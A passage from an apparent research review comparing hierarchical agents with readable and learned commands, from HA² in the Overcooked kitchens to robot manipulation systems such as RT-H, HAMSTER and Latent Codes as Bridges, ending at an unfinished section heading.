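The worker and manager train separately. In each practice round, the worker gets one subtask, and the round ends when the worker interacts with something or runs out of time. It earns 1 point for completing the right subtask and loses 1 otherwise. Small bonuses encourage it to use counters that save walking and to add onions to the fullest pot. After each round, the system picks another subtask that is possible in the current state, favouring those the worker has practised least. The worker therefore practises in situations that rarely arise in sensible play, such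 as holding a dish when no soup is cooking.

The worker observes a set of seven-by-seven grids centred on the cook. HA² adds another grid that marks the squares where the worker can complete the current subtask. For "place onion in pot", it marks every pot that isn't full. If the manager chooses "unknown", the grid is blank. The worker receives the manager's choice through this grid, but a person can read the same choice as a phrase.

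The manager learns from the usual reward of 20 points per soup. A mask removes every subtask that is impossible at that moment, so a manager whose cook is holding an onion has only two named subtasks to choose between. The manager chooses again at every timestep, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found improved both the final score and the speed of learning. They also tried giving their agents memory, but those agents did worse. Without memory, HA² can respond only to what it currently observes, so it can't learn about its teammate over a game.

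### Results with new teammates

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained one version of HA² with a partner that imitates a human player, as in BCP, and another with a varied population of agents, as in FCP. They also trained a flat policy with each kind of partner. Every agent trained for 48 hours on the same type of processor. The flat policies completed about 119 million timesteps and HA² about 66 million, because HA² runs two networks at each step.

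Each score below is an average over three unfamiliar teammates: an agent trained with copies of itself, a human proxy, and an agent that acts at random.

| Kitchen | Flat, BCP | HA², BCP partner | Flat, FCP | HA², FCP partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 199.9 | 278.3 | 210.8 | 293.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 79.2 | 133.3 | 138.6 | 147.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 17.1 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 99.9 |
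| Cramped Room | 143.1 | 177.7 | 183.9 | 185.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 73.1 | 77.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Average | 102.5 | 151.6 | 133.0 | 157.0 |

HA² scored 48% more than BCP, or about two and a half extra soups per game, and 18% more than FCP, or a little over one extra soup. The advantage over BCP is fairly well spread across layouts, except in Forced Coordination. But Asymmetric Advantages accounts for 69% of the advantage over FCP and Counter Circuit for another 21%, and the two agents were almost level in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination. FCP's scores in Asymmetric Advantages also varied widely between training runs.

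The studies with people are better evidence. Each participant played two 80-second games in each of the five kitchens, one with HA² and one with the matching flat policy, without being told which was which. After exclusions, the BCP comparison had 47 participants and the FCP comparison had 24. HA² scored at least 18.3% higher in both comparisons. Its advantage was significant overall and in three kitchens, including Forced Coordination. In the other two, the flat policies already scored close to the best that two people had achieved together.

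Participants preferred HA² to BCP in 58% of the pairs of games and to FCP in 65%. In both comparisons, they rated HA² significantly more understandable, intelligent and cooperative.

Participants never saw the agent's subtasks, so these ratings describe only how it behaved. *Evaluating XAI Support* (2026) tested whether sharing the subtasks helps, using HA²'s original worker and a new manager in Counter Circuit. Of its 38 players, 24 were told through text or speech what the agent was about to do. They averaged 114 points, while the 14 who received no messages averaged 125. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect, but it gives no sign that knowing the subtasks raised scores.

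### Kitchens with two tiles swapped

For the second test, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues swapped two tiles in each kitchen and gave the agents no further training. They had no unfamiliar agents trained in the new kitchens, so they paired each agent with a copy of itself. The figures after ± show variation between five training runs.

| Altered kitchen | Flat, BCP | HA², BCP partner | Flat, FCP | HA², FCP partners |
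|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 23.6 ± 41.5 | 157.2 ± 40.4 | 7.6 ± 14.2 | 208.0 ± 28.1 |
| Coordination Ring | 11.6 ± 11.4 | 152.8 ± 7.0 | 22.8 ± 6.4 | 143.2 ± 12.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.0 ± 2.5 | 70.0 ± 15.8 | 9.2 ± 14.5 | 110.0 ± 35.5 |
| Cramped Room | 5.6 ± 2.9 | 162.4 ± 15.2 | 0.8 ± 1.6 | 154.8 ± 36.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 10.4 ± 8.9 | 17.2 ± 31.5 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 20.8 ± 31.7 |
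| Average | 10.6 | 111.9 | 8.7 | 127.3 |

HA² scored 10.6 times as much as BCP and 14.6 times as much as FCP. The ratios are so high partly because the flat policies delivered only about one soup every two games. HA² delivered about five more soups per game than BCP and six more than FCP, which is still a very large lead for a layout change of two tiles.

The results don't show how much the altered layouts lowered HA²'s own scores. Its scores in the original kitchens are averages over three unfamiliar teammates, one of which acted at random, while its scores in the altered ones are with a copy of itself. One version scored higher in the altered Coordination Ring than in the original, 152.8 against 133.3, presumably because a copy is a better teammate than an agent acting at random. The experiment also didn't test HA² with a new teammate in a new kitchen, which is what a household robot would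 face.

Forced Coordination is the exception. Both versions of HA² delivered only about one soup per game there, and even that average is misleading. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors, but five non-negative scores averaging 17.2 can't have a standard error above 17.2, and the reported figure is 31.5. The figures make sense as standard deviations, in which case one training run of each version must have scored at least 59 points and the other four must have averaged about 11 or less. So most runs of HA² nearly or completely failed in this kitchen.

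This is also the kitchen that depends most on teamwork. As *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains, one cook has the ingredients and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving area, so they must pass everything across a counter. HA²'s list includes "place onion on counter" but doesn't specify which counter, so two agents can share the list and still fail to agree on where to hand things over.

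### What else could explain the gain?

The test in the altered kitchens compared HA² with two flat policies. It shows that this hierarchy performed better than no hierarchy, but not whether a hierarchy with learned messages would have performed just as well.

The extra grid probably explains much of the result. When a pot moves, the game's code marks its new position, and the worker goes there. An index would therefore work as well as a sentence, since HA² would play exactly as before if "place onion in pot" were called "message 7" and still produced the same marks.

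The flat policies also received the pots' positions in the same cook-centred view. Their input did not mark which objects mattered at that moment, so they had to learn this from the five original kitchens.

The mask also helps because it comes from the rules of the game, which don't change when tiles move. It therefore keeps HA²'s manager from choosing impossible subtasks even in kitchens it wasn't trained on, a protection the flat policies lacked.

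Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that the way the two levels learn also helps. A flat policy trained with a particular partner can pick up odd habits, such as waiting to put an onion in the pot until its partner stands in a certain place. HA²'s worker gets no reward for what its partner does, and its manager doesn't control movement, so neither should learn such habits. This is plausible, but it would apply to any worker trained separately from its manager, whether or not people could read the manager's messages.

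So the names matter mainly to the people building the system. A programmer knows when "place onion in pot" is possible and which squares to mark for it, but can't write the same rules for a learned code whose meaning nobody knows. If HA²'s robustness comes from the grid and the mask, readable subtasks still helped by making both easy to write. Writing them takes extra engineering work, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge, and it could be much harder outside a game whose code already tracks where everything is.

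### HA² and HiPT

HiPT is the obvious learned hierarchy to compare with HA². Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared them using the HiPT scores that Loo and colleagues had published, rather than training HiPT themselves. HA² averaged 157 to HiPT's 134 with a human proxy (17% higher) and 165 to 131 with people (26% higher). It also needed about a fifteenth as many training steps.

However, scores from different papers are a poor guide because the same method can get very different results. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* retrained both FCP and HiPT for 10 million steps, a hundredth of HiPT's original training. The table shows how much the averages over the five kitchens vary.

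| Method | Who trained it | With a human proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Strouse and colleagues | 157 | 119 |
| FCP | Loo and colleagues | 123 | about 112 |
| FCP | *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination* | 69 | not tested |
| HiPT | Loo and colleagues | 134 | 131 |
| HiPT | *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination* | 59 | 64 |
| HA² | Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | 157 | 165 |

HA² scores 23 points higher than HiPT when paired with a human proxy, but FCP's score varies by 88 points and HiPT's by 75. The original FCP agent, which is non-hierarchical, also ties with HA² when paired with the proxy.

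The proxies differed. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues made two changes that improved their imitations of human players, then used the better of two models as the proxy. A more capable proxy would raise the score of any agent that played with it.

The games with people also ran at different speeds. Loo and colleagues ran 400 timesteps of HiPT's games in 60 seconds, while Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the same number of HA²'s in 80 seconds. HiPT's human partners therefore had a quarter less time for each move, which could account for some of HA²'s larger lead with people.

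The agents differ in other ways too. HiPT keeps each strategy for 20 to 40 timesteps, has memory, and uses settings that Loo and colleagues adjusted for each kitchen. HA² chooses at every timestep, has no memory, and uses one model for all five kitchens. Even if HA² is the better agent, the comparison can't show that its readable subtasks are the reason.

Newer learned hierarchies haven't settled the question. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination* rewards the worker for behaving differently under each skill, whereas HiPT rewards the manager. In a test with 24 people, its agent averaged 95 points, compared with 64 for the retrained HiPT, but the test didn't include HA² or any altered kitchens. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) train each skill to produce similar patterns of play with similar partners. They also focus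 on new partners within a single environment.

### Training in many kitchens

The flat baselines compared with HA² were trained in only five kitchens. They may have failed in the altered kitchens because they were trained on too few layouts, rather than because they lacked a hierarchy.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the effect of layouts directly. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a flat policy with copies of itself in constantly changing kitchens. A program keeps only the walls of one of the five standard layouts and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random. It makes sure the cooks can reach what they need and sometimes rotates the kitchen. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

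Jha and colleagues then tested the agents in 100 generated kitchens they had never seen, with partners from separate training runs. FCP and another flat method, E3T, had each trained in a single kitchen, and neither scored a point in any of the 100. CEC did significantly better than every other method, though it had no manager or list of subtasks and had never trained with a varied set of partners.

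A flat policy can cope with moved pots if it has trained in enough kitchens. Jha and colleagues think that an agent trained in only one kitchen learns instructions like "move to the third cell from the left and interact", and that training in many kitchens forces an agent to learn the structure of the task. In Counter Circuit, CEC agents spent most of their time near the pots, onions, dishes and serving area, while ordinary agents tended to follow one fixed route. CEC may therefore have learned something like HA²'s subtasks without being given a list, although where an agent spends its time is only indirect evidence of what it has learned.

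CEC needed memory as well as a variety of kitchens, because agents without memory failed to learn when the kitchens changed. The flat baselines in HA² had no memory, so they differed from CEC in more than the number of kitchens.

The new kitchens were also similar to the training kitchens, since they came from the same generator and had the same five sets of walls. The change was smaller for HA², but it had trained on only five kitchens.

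Other attempts to train agents in many kitchens have had mixed results. Jha and colleagues report that agents in the 2024 benchmark Overcooked Generalisation Challenge did poorly with new partners in new kitchens, and that its generator could produce kitchens where the task was impossible. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* checked that cooks could reach everything in its generated kitchens, and found that choosing practice kitchens by the agent's score worked better than by regret, the estimated gap between that score and the best possible one.

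CEC's advantage was less clear with people. In a study with 80 participants, it scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which, unlike CEC, had trained in the kitchens used for the study. Participants still gave CEC higher ratings, and it bumped into them less often.

Jha and colleagues varied the partners and the kitchens together by adding E3T's unpredictable partners to CEC, but the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

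Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent that could handle both new teammates and altered layouts. They first trained partners in many kitchens, saving each one at three stages of training, as in FCP. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens. This agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move. Its scores dropped clearly without this extra task.

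The resulting agent, CECP, beat CEC in 100 new kitchens. In a study with 73 people, each of whom played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, CECP scored significantly higher than each of the five other agents, including CEC. Unlike CECP, four of those agents had trained in the kitchens used in the study. Participants also found CECP less frustrating and better at adapting to them.

The CECP result is stronger evidence of generalisation than HA²'s, because both the people and the kitchens were new to the agent. It also shows that an agent doesn't need a readable list of subtasks to cope with both changes at once. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare CECP with HA², so adding subtasks might still improve CECP.

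The shared list of subtasks may substitute for training experience. CECP and its six training partners each trained for 3 billion timesteps, 21 billion in total. HA² and its eight FCP partners needed about 146 million, less than 1% as many. Jha and colleagues can simulate 10 million timesteps a minute, so the difference matters little in their setting, but it would matter much more for a robot that has to practise in real kitchens.

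### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a named interface and a learned one under the same conditions and then changes the layout. A fair comparison would give both agents the same networks, observations, partners, kitchens and number of timesteps, and let both managers choose equally often. One manager would choose from HA²'s eleven named subtasks, and the other from eleven codes learned jointly with its worker, perhaps using HiPT's influence reward to keep the codes distinct.

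The extra grid is the main difficulty, because nobody can decide in advance which squares to mark for a code with no fixed meaning. One solution is to remove the grid from both agents. If the agent with named subtasks then does no better in altered kitchens than the agent with learned codes, the grid was probably responsible for most of HA²'s robustness. The mask would also need to be removed from both agents.

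Another solution is to keep the grid and let the learned manager mark any squares. HA²'s worker already receives its instructions as marked squares, so both managers could use the same worker, frozen after training. *Evaluating XAI Support* has shown that a new manager can direct HA²'s original worker. Sharing this worker would favour the named subtasks, since it was trained only on the patterns of marks that correspond to them. Better results from the learned manager would therefore be more convincing than better results from the manager that uses named subtasks.

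Both agents should play in the original and altered kitchens, with copies of themselves and with strangers in each. This would show how much of any loss comes from the new layout and how much from the new teammate. Repeating the experiment with five, fifty and several thousand training kitchens would test whether named subtasks substitute for experience. If they do, their advantage should shrink as the number of kitchens grows. Forced Coordination would need many more than five training runs, because a single good run can account for most of the average.

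## Which readable commands help robots most in unfamiliar conditions?

In HA², the game's code marks the right squares for the worker, but a robot has to find the pot in a camera image, possibly without having seen one like it. How hard this is depends partly on whether the manager's command contains an object's name, a direction or a position in the image.

Most hierarchical robots use short sentences as commands. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes sentences as flexible but possibly ambiguous, computer code as precise but brittle, and goal images as rich in information but demanding to generate. The review attributes the current preference for language to its compatibility with vision-language models, which already read and write it. This practical reason doesn't settle whether workers follow sentences better than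 other readable commands.

### Subtasks in ordinary language

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager that turns open-ended requests into short commands. If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, the manager might send the worker "pick up one piece of lettuce" instead of the original request. The manager chooses again every second, or immediately if the person interrupts. It also receives the camera images, so it can work out what "that's not trash" refers to.

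Shi and colleagues trained the manager on examples that pair people's requests with robot commands. To make them, they cut recordings of remotely controlled robots into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each skill. A vision-language model then generated a request that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for "pick up KitKat". The finished system matched people's intentions better than flat VLAs and completed more of its tasks, including some that needed new combinations of skills.

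The robot model π0.5 has one network for both levels. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write its policy as

π(a, g | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, g) π(g | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the overall instruction and g is the subtask. The instruction affects the actions only through the subtask, so the two levels can learn from different data. Recordings of other robots help with the movements, while web data and recordings of people talking a robot through a task help with choosing subtasks. This was useful because Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources.

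π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. This is strong evidence that a robot with language subtasks can cope with unfamiliar places. It doesn't show how much the subtasks contributed, because the wide range of training data also helped.

Large systems still used language subtasks in 2026. When the manager in *τ0-VLA* has low confidence in a subtask, it uses extra computation to propose several, predict an image of each result, and score the images. The full system completed more long tasks than the same worker given only the overall instruction. However, a correct subtask helps little if the worker can't recognise the object it names.

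### Commands for single movements

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller steps. Before each action, the system predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". Picking up a can and pouring from a cup are different tasks, but they involve the same movements until the robot grasps the object, so practice at one should help with the other.

People labelling such short movements often misjudged the direction because of the camera angle, or mislabelled the point where one movement changed into the next. Belkhale and colleagues instead wrote a program that derives the labels from the robot's recorded motion. It ignores small movements and names the rest in order of size, for example "move arm forward and close gripper". The program produced more than 2,500 phrases for 100,000 demonstrations.

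RT-H's worker receives the image and the overall task along with the phrase, so it can adapt its movement to the situation. It responded to "move arm forward" by tilting the arm to grasp a napkin in one task, and by angling the arm slightly downwards to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser in another.

Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H on eight of the hardest tasks in its training data, such as opening a jar of pistachios, with ten trials per task. RT-H succeeded in 32 of the 80 trials (40%), while RT-2, the flat policy it was based on, succeeded in 20 (25%). With this few trials, the difference could be due to chance, though that is unlikely.

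The experiment also tested two kinds of numbered label in place of the phrases, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons between readable and unreadable messages on a real robot.

- **Action clusters.** K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar data, sorted the robot's actions into 256 clusters, and the manager sent the number of a cluster. The clusters, a learned abstraction, did slightly worse than phrases overall but better on opening and closing the jar, the two hardest tasks.
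- **One-hot labels.** Each phrase received its own number. This version did much worse than the phrases, although its numbers stood for exactly the same movements.

Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the clusters described movements in finer detail, which helped with precise work, but were harder for the manager to predict across many tasks. They conclude from the one-hot result that the structure of language helps a lot.

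The clusters complicate that conclusion, because they were also bare numbers and did nearly as well as the phrases. This may be because there were only 256 clusters, while the one-hot version had to learn a separate label for every phrase, including rare ones. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their simulated table, where one-hot labels worked well until there were too many.

These comparisons all used familiar tasks. Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H in unfamiliar conditions only against RT-2 and a close variant of RT-H. In a new building with different lighting and floors, RT-H did better than RT-2, especially at standing objects upright and at opening and closing drawers. With new objects such as pears, RT-H succeeded 65% of the time and RT-2 55%, but there were only 50 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither test shows whether robots handle change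 better with phrases than with clusters.

### Correcting the robot in words

People can also correct a readable command. If RT-H is about to fail, an operator can type "move arm left", and the worker acts on that phrase instead of the manager's. With these corrections, RT-H succeeded nearly every time on the eight tasks.

Belkhale and colleagues then collected 30 corrected episodes for each task and retrained RT-H only on choosing phrases, which raised its success rate without help from 40% to 63%. They also corrected RT-2 by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality system, but training on those corrections lowered its success rate from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the operators' movements differed too much from the original training data. Correcting a phrase avoids this problem because the worker still produces the movement.

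The results also suggest that RT-H had more trouble choosing the right phrase than following it. On recorded kitchen tasks, the error in its predicted actions fell from 24.9 to 17.9 when Belkhale and colleagues gave the worker the correct phrase instead of the manager's guess. RT-2's error was 30.2. In tasks RT-H had never practised, such as unstacking cups, it could pick up the object by itself and needed only a few corrections to finish, but Belkhale and colleagues showed only examples of this and didn't measure a success rate.

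### A path drawn on the picture

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a drawn path instead of words to command the worker. The manager receives a camera picture and an instruction, and predicts a series of points for the robot's hand to follow. Each point has two coordinates and a note of whether the gripper is open or closed. The system draws the path on the picture, with a gradual colour change to show direction and circles to mark where the gripper opens or closes. The worker follows the path using three-dimensional information from depth cameras.

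Paths make it easier to find training data. A recording of a different robot, or of a human hand, contains a usable path even if it lacks the motor commands the new robot needs. Li and colleagues trained the manager on 770,000 pointing exercises, 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 paths from real robots. None of this data came from the test setting. Only the worker needed demonstrations from that setting, and 320 were enough.

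Li and colleagues tested HAMSTER on 74 tasks with changes to the objects, lighting, table texture, wording and spatial relations. Averaged over seven kinds of change, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, a non-hierarchical vision-language-action model fine-tuned on the same 320 demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe this as a 50% relative gain but elsewhere say HAMSTER did more than twice as well, so the 50% figure is safer to use.

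HAMSTER had more training data than OpenVLA, which might explain some of its advantage. Li and colleagues partly tested this by giving OpenVLA the same simulated demonstrations, but its score on a set of basic tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.54. A simulation experiment provides better evidence that the path itself helps, because it compared the same type of worker with and without a path. Across a range of visual changes, the worker succeeded 46% of the time with a path and 35% without one.

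How the worker receives the path also matters. Moving the camera lowered OpenVLA's score from 0.60 to 0.23 and HAMSTER's from 0.83 to 0.73, in ten trials at each camera position. When Li and colleagues gave the worker the path as a separate image instead of drawing it over the camera picture, HAMSTER scored 1.00 with the camera in its usual place and 0.98 with it moved. They suggest that the worker's image processing had been breaking up the drawn line.

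Li and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional path can't convey force or rotation. It can guide the hand to a jar's lid, for instance, but can't specify how hard to grip the lid or how far to turn it. They suggest learned interfaces as a possible solution. Latent Codes as Bridges takes this approach.

### Adding depth to the path

A two-dimensional path also leaves out height. Suppose a camera hangs one metre above a table, and the robot should carry a cup 20 centimetres above the surface. The path should pass 80 centimetres from the camera. HAMSTER's manager predicts only a position in the picture, so the system uses the distance to whatever is visible there, which is the tabletop one metre away. The whole path therefore lies on the table and other surfaces. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this the graffiti effect in *3D HAMSTER*.

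Hwang and colleagues' manager also predicts a distance for each point, using a depth camera. The system adds the resulting path to the worker's three-dimensional scan of the scene. They trained the same type of worker with no path, with HAMSTER's path and with their own, then tested each version on 11 simulated tasks. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Conditions | No path | 2D path | 3D path |
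|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
| Different table | 30.3% | 42.3% | 39.6% |
| Distracting objects | 36.4% | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| Camera moved | 46.8% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| All changes at once | 0.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Average over all conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |

In unchanged conditions, the worker did worse with a two-dimensional path than with no path. With a three-dimensional path, it did better than with no path in every condition shown, although the gain was small when the camera moved. It did slightly worse with the three-dimensional path than with the two-dimensional one when the table was different, and no better when all the changes were combined. Depth may not account for all of the improvement over HAMSTER, because the two kinds of path came from different managers, and Hwang and colleagues' manager was newer and had trained on different data.

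On a real robot, the version with three-dimensional paths averaged 80% for pressing buttons, 68% for pouring and 62% for picking up and placing objects. The same type of worker with two-dimensional paths averaged 60%, 45% and 46%. π0.5, which Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 74%, 41% and 40%. It was perfect at picking and placing in familiar conditions, but scored 15% when objects were at new heights or the instructions referred to their relative positions. The version with three-dimensional paths scored 90% and 40% in the same two conditions.

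These figures include partial credit and come from only about five trials per condition. Hwang and colleagues treat π0.5 as a flat policy, so the test doesn't compare a path with a language subtask.

### Six styles of command for one worker

RT-H and HAMSTER each use one kind of readable command. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues train a worker, which they call a Steerable Policy, to accept six kinds, so the kinds can be compared.

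| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "Move left" |
| Gripper trace | Move through a list of positions in the picture |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given position |
| Combination | Move left from one position to the carrot at another |

Existing robot recordings rarely have such varied labels, so Chen and colleagues produced them automatically. They started with 38,000 task labels from Bridge, a public collection of robot-arm recordings. Software tracked the objects and the gripper through each recording. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0, then divided the recording into subtasks and rewrote each subtask in the different styles, using the tracked positions to fill in coordinates. This produced 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, the system picked a suitable command at random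 for each frame, so the worker learned the same movement from many descriptions.

In the first test, a person acted as the manager and had to wait at least two seconds between commands so they could not steer the arm continuously. With all six styles available, the robot completed nearly every task. Chen and colleagues then restricted the person to one style at a time.

Points and traces worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the worker could grasp whatever was at the given position without knowing its name. Motions worked best for tasks involving spatial relations and were the best single style overall. Task and subtask wording was not the best style in any category, although it was reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

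Motion commands worked surprisingly well, though ones like "move left" seem vague, because the worker adapted its movement to suit the situation. If its gripper was empty, it usually moved left and down towards something it could pick up. If it was already holding an object, it might move left and up towards a container. The worker had learned this from recordings in which a leftward movement was usually part of a sensible task. This could go wrong if there were two objects on the same side, because either would be a reasonable target.

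The test favours detailed commands in two ways. A person who sends "move left" has already found the object and worked out how to reach it, but "pick up the hammer" leaves both jobs to the worker. The worker had also practised less with commands that name the task, which made up only about one in ten of the commands for a typical frame. The results therefore show what this worker could do with an expert manager, but an automatic manager would also have to be able to produce the commands.

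### Managers that choose the style

Chen and colleagues next trained a vision-language model as the manager. The manager writes a short explanation of what the robot should do, then a command, which the worker follows for five steps. They compared this system with the flat OpenVLA and with Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT), a single model that writes out its reasoning before acting. They also tested a version of the manager that sends commands without explanations.

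| Test | OpenVLA | ECoT | Manager without explanations | Full manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting familiar vegetables in a pot or bowl | 72.2% | 88.9% | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| Placing objects on or in a raised target | 8.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Putting a toothbrush on a plate | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 50.5% | 77.5% | 66.7% | 84.6% |

The full manager did much better than OpenVLA, but its seven-point lead over ECoT is small enough to be due to chance. Without the explanations, the manager lost about half of its advantage over OpenVLA. When the target was raised, the commands alone were enough and the explanations made no difference. The explanations helped considerably with the toothbrush, an object that Bridge's labels never mention. A second Steerable Policy, based on π0.5, scored 83.7% with the full manager, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary π0.5 fine-tuned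 on the same recordings.

The last test gives the clearest evidence about the choice of command. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 as the manager without training it for the job. They gave it descriptions of the command styles and a history of its earlier commands and the resulting pictures. One version of the manager could send only subtasks, while the other could use several command styles. They scored each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed. The table shows the average score across the two prompts for each type of task.

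| Type of task | Flat OpenVLA | Subtasks only | Several styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one object on a plate | 32.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| Sorting food and toys | 46.7% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Stacking pots | 42.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Left and right | 70.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 50.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 48% | 64% | 84% |

The manager with several styles of command did better than the subtask-only version on all ten prompts. With unfamiliar objects, the subtask-only version did no better than having no manager at all. In one attempt with several styles, the robot kept mistaking a vegetable for the hammer. The manager detected this and issued the command "move right and up to the hammer handle". A subtask-only manager can command the robot to drop the vegetable, but then has to repeat "reach for the hammer", which leads to the same mistake. *When Instructions Retrieve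 Trajectories* (2026) found a related problem in which a robot given a modified instruction performed another familiar task in 21 of 30 attempts.

### How much detail should a command contain?

According to Belkhale and colleagues, a more detailed command gives the worker more guidance but is harder for the manager to predict. Gripper traces, for example, were among the best commands for unfamiliar objects when a person drew them, but Gemini 3.0 produced them so poorly that Chen and colleagues removed them from its options.

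The commands most natural to people are not always the ones the worker follows best. People divide a job into subtasks such as "pick up the hammer", which makes these commands human-aligned. Coordinates are a less natural way to identify an object, but they can be more useful than the name to a robot that has never encountered a hammer. A person can still read the command and check the position against the picture. This example also suggests that the best level of detail can change during a task. A name may be enough for a familiar object, for instance, but the manager may have to switch to a direction after a mistake.

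Other recent systems combine words with spatial guidance. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) pairs each written subgoal with a picture of the intended result, because language alone doesn't specify the exact position or points of contact. In *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026), the manager lists the finished and remaining steps and adds a path for the robot's hand. When the robot picked up sushi instead of corn, the manager added the subtask "Drop the sushi" and drew a path to recover. *GT-VLA* (2026) also turns the manager's plan into a path on the picture, arguing that hierarchy is useful but doesn't by itself stop workers from repeating memorised movements. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0.7 uses a small world model to generate pictures of its subgoals.

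A wider choice of commands also gives the manager more to learn about its worker. Chen and colleagues found that most of their system's failures came from the manager's limited understanding of what the worker could do. For example, the manager sometimes sent the correct next subtask, but the worker picked up the object it had just put down. A command to move away without grasping would have worked better, but the manager rarely found it. Chen and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to teach managers which style of command works in which situation.

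## When do learned latent codes work better than readable commands?

A manager that writes readable commands has to learn which ones its worker can follow. If it sends a latent code instead, training can use the worker's mistakes to correct the manager directly.

This is one of three arguments for latent codes. Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *From LLMs to Actions*, also argue that some movements are hard to describe in words. A language model can plan with skills called "go to" or "pick", but it would struggle to write step-by-step instructions for a dance. HAMSTER's drawn paths are similarly limited because they can't convey force or rotation. The third argument is that a vector can carry nuances that a phrase leaves out.

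The third argument is easy to overstate, because longer sentences can close much of the gap in information. A choice among RT-H's 2,500 phrases carries about 11 bits, while a vector of 32 numbers, each rounded to one of 16 levels, can carry 128. But ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry nearly 100. The worker also has to learn to use the information. Jiang and colleagues' worker did far worse with a lossless code of the sentence than with the sentence itself.

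When the manager sends the worker a number, training can pass the slope of the worker's error, called the gradient, back to the manager. Suppose the manager sends a number z, the worker moves its hand 2z centimetres, and the correct movement is 1 centimetre. If z is 0.4, the hand moves 0.8 centimetres and the squared error, (2z − 1)², is 0.04. The slope of the error is 4(2z − 1) = −0.8, so a slightly larger z would reduce the error.

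Suppose the manager can send only "near" or "far", and sends whichever it scores higher. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change the word, so the slope of the worker's error with respect to the scores is zero. The manager can still learn from examples of correct commands or from trial and error, but not directly from the size of the worker's mistake.

This feedback doesn't always help. FuN, for example, did worse with it.

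### Latent Codes as Bridges

In Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB), a system by Shentu and colleagues, the manager is LLaVA, a model that handles text and images and is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The worker is a robot policy that already follows short text commands.

LCB adds an ACT token to the manager's vocabulary. If someone asks the robot to push the block nearest a corner to another of the same colour, the manager might write that it will move the blue cube to the blue moon, followed by the ACT token. The manager's last layer has a vector for every token it processes. LCB takes the vector for the ACT token and converts it to the size the worker expects. The worker receives this converted vector, z, but not the sentence.

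Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = λ₁L_policy + λ₂L_LM + λ₃L_CLIP

- L_policy measures how far the worker's actions differ from the demonstrated ones. Its gradient reaches the manager through z.
- L_LM measures how badly the manager predicts the correct reply, including the ACT token.
- L_CLIP penalises z for pointing away from the vector that represents the correct text command. That vector comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions.

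The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts. Shentu and colleagues found the third term necessary to keep the codes compatible with a worker that had learned from text. For the same reason, they froze the worker at first and trained only the manager. LCB's learned code therefore starts close to an encoded sentence and can move away from it where that improves the robot's actions.

### LCB against language commands

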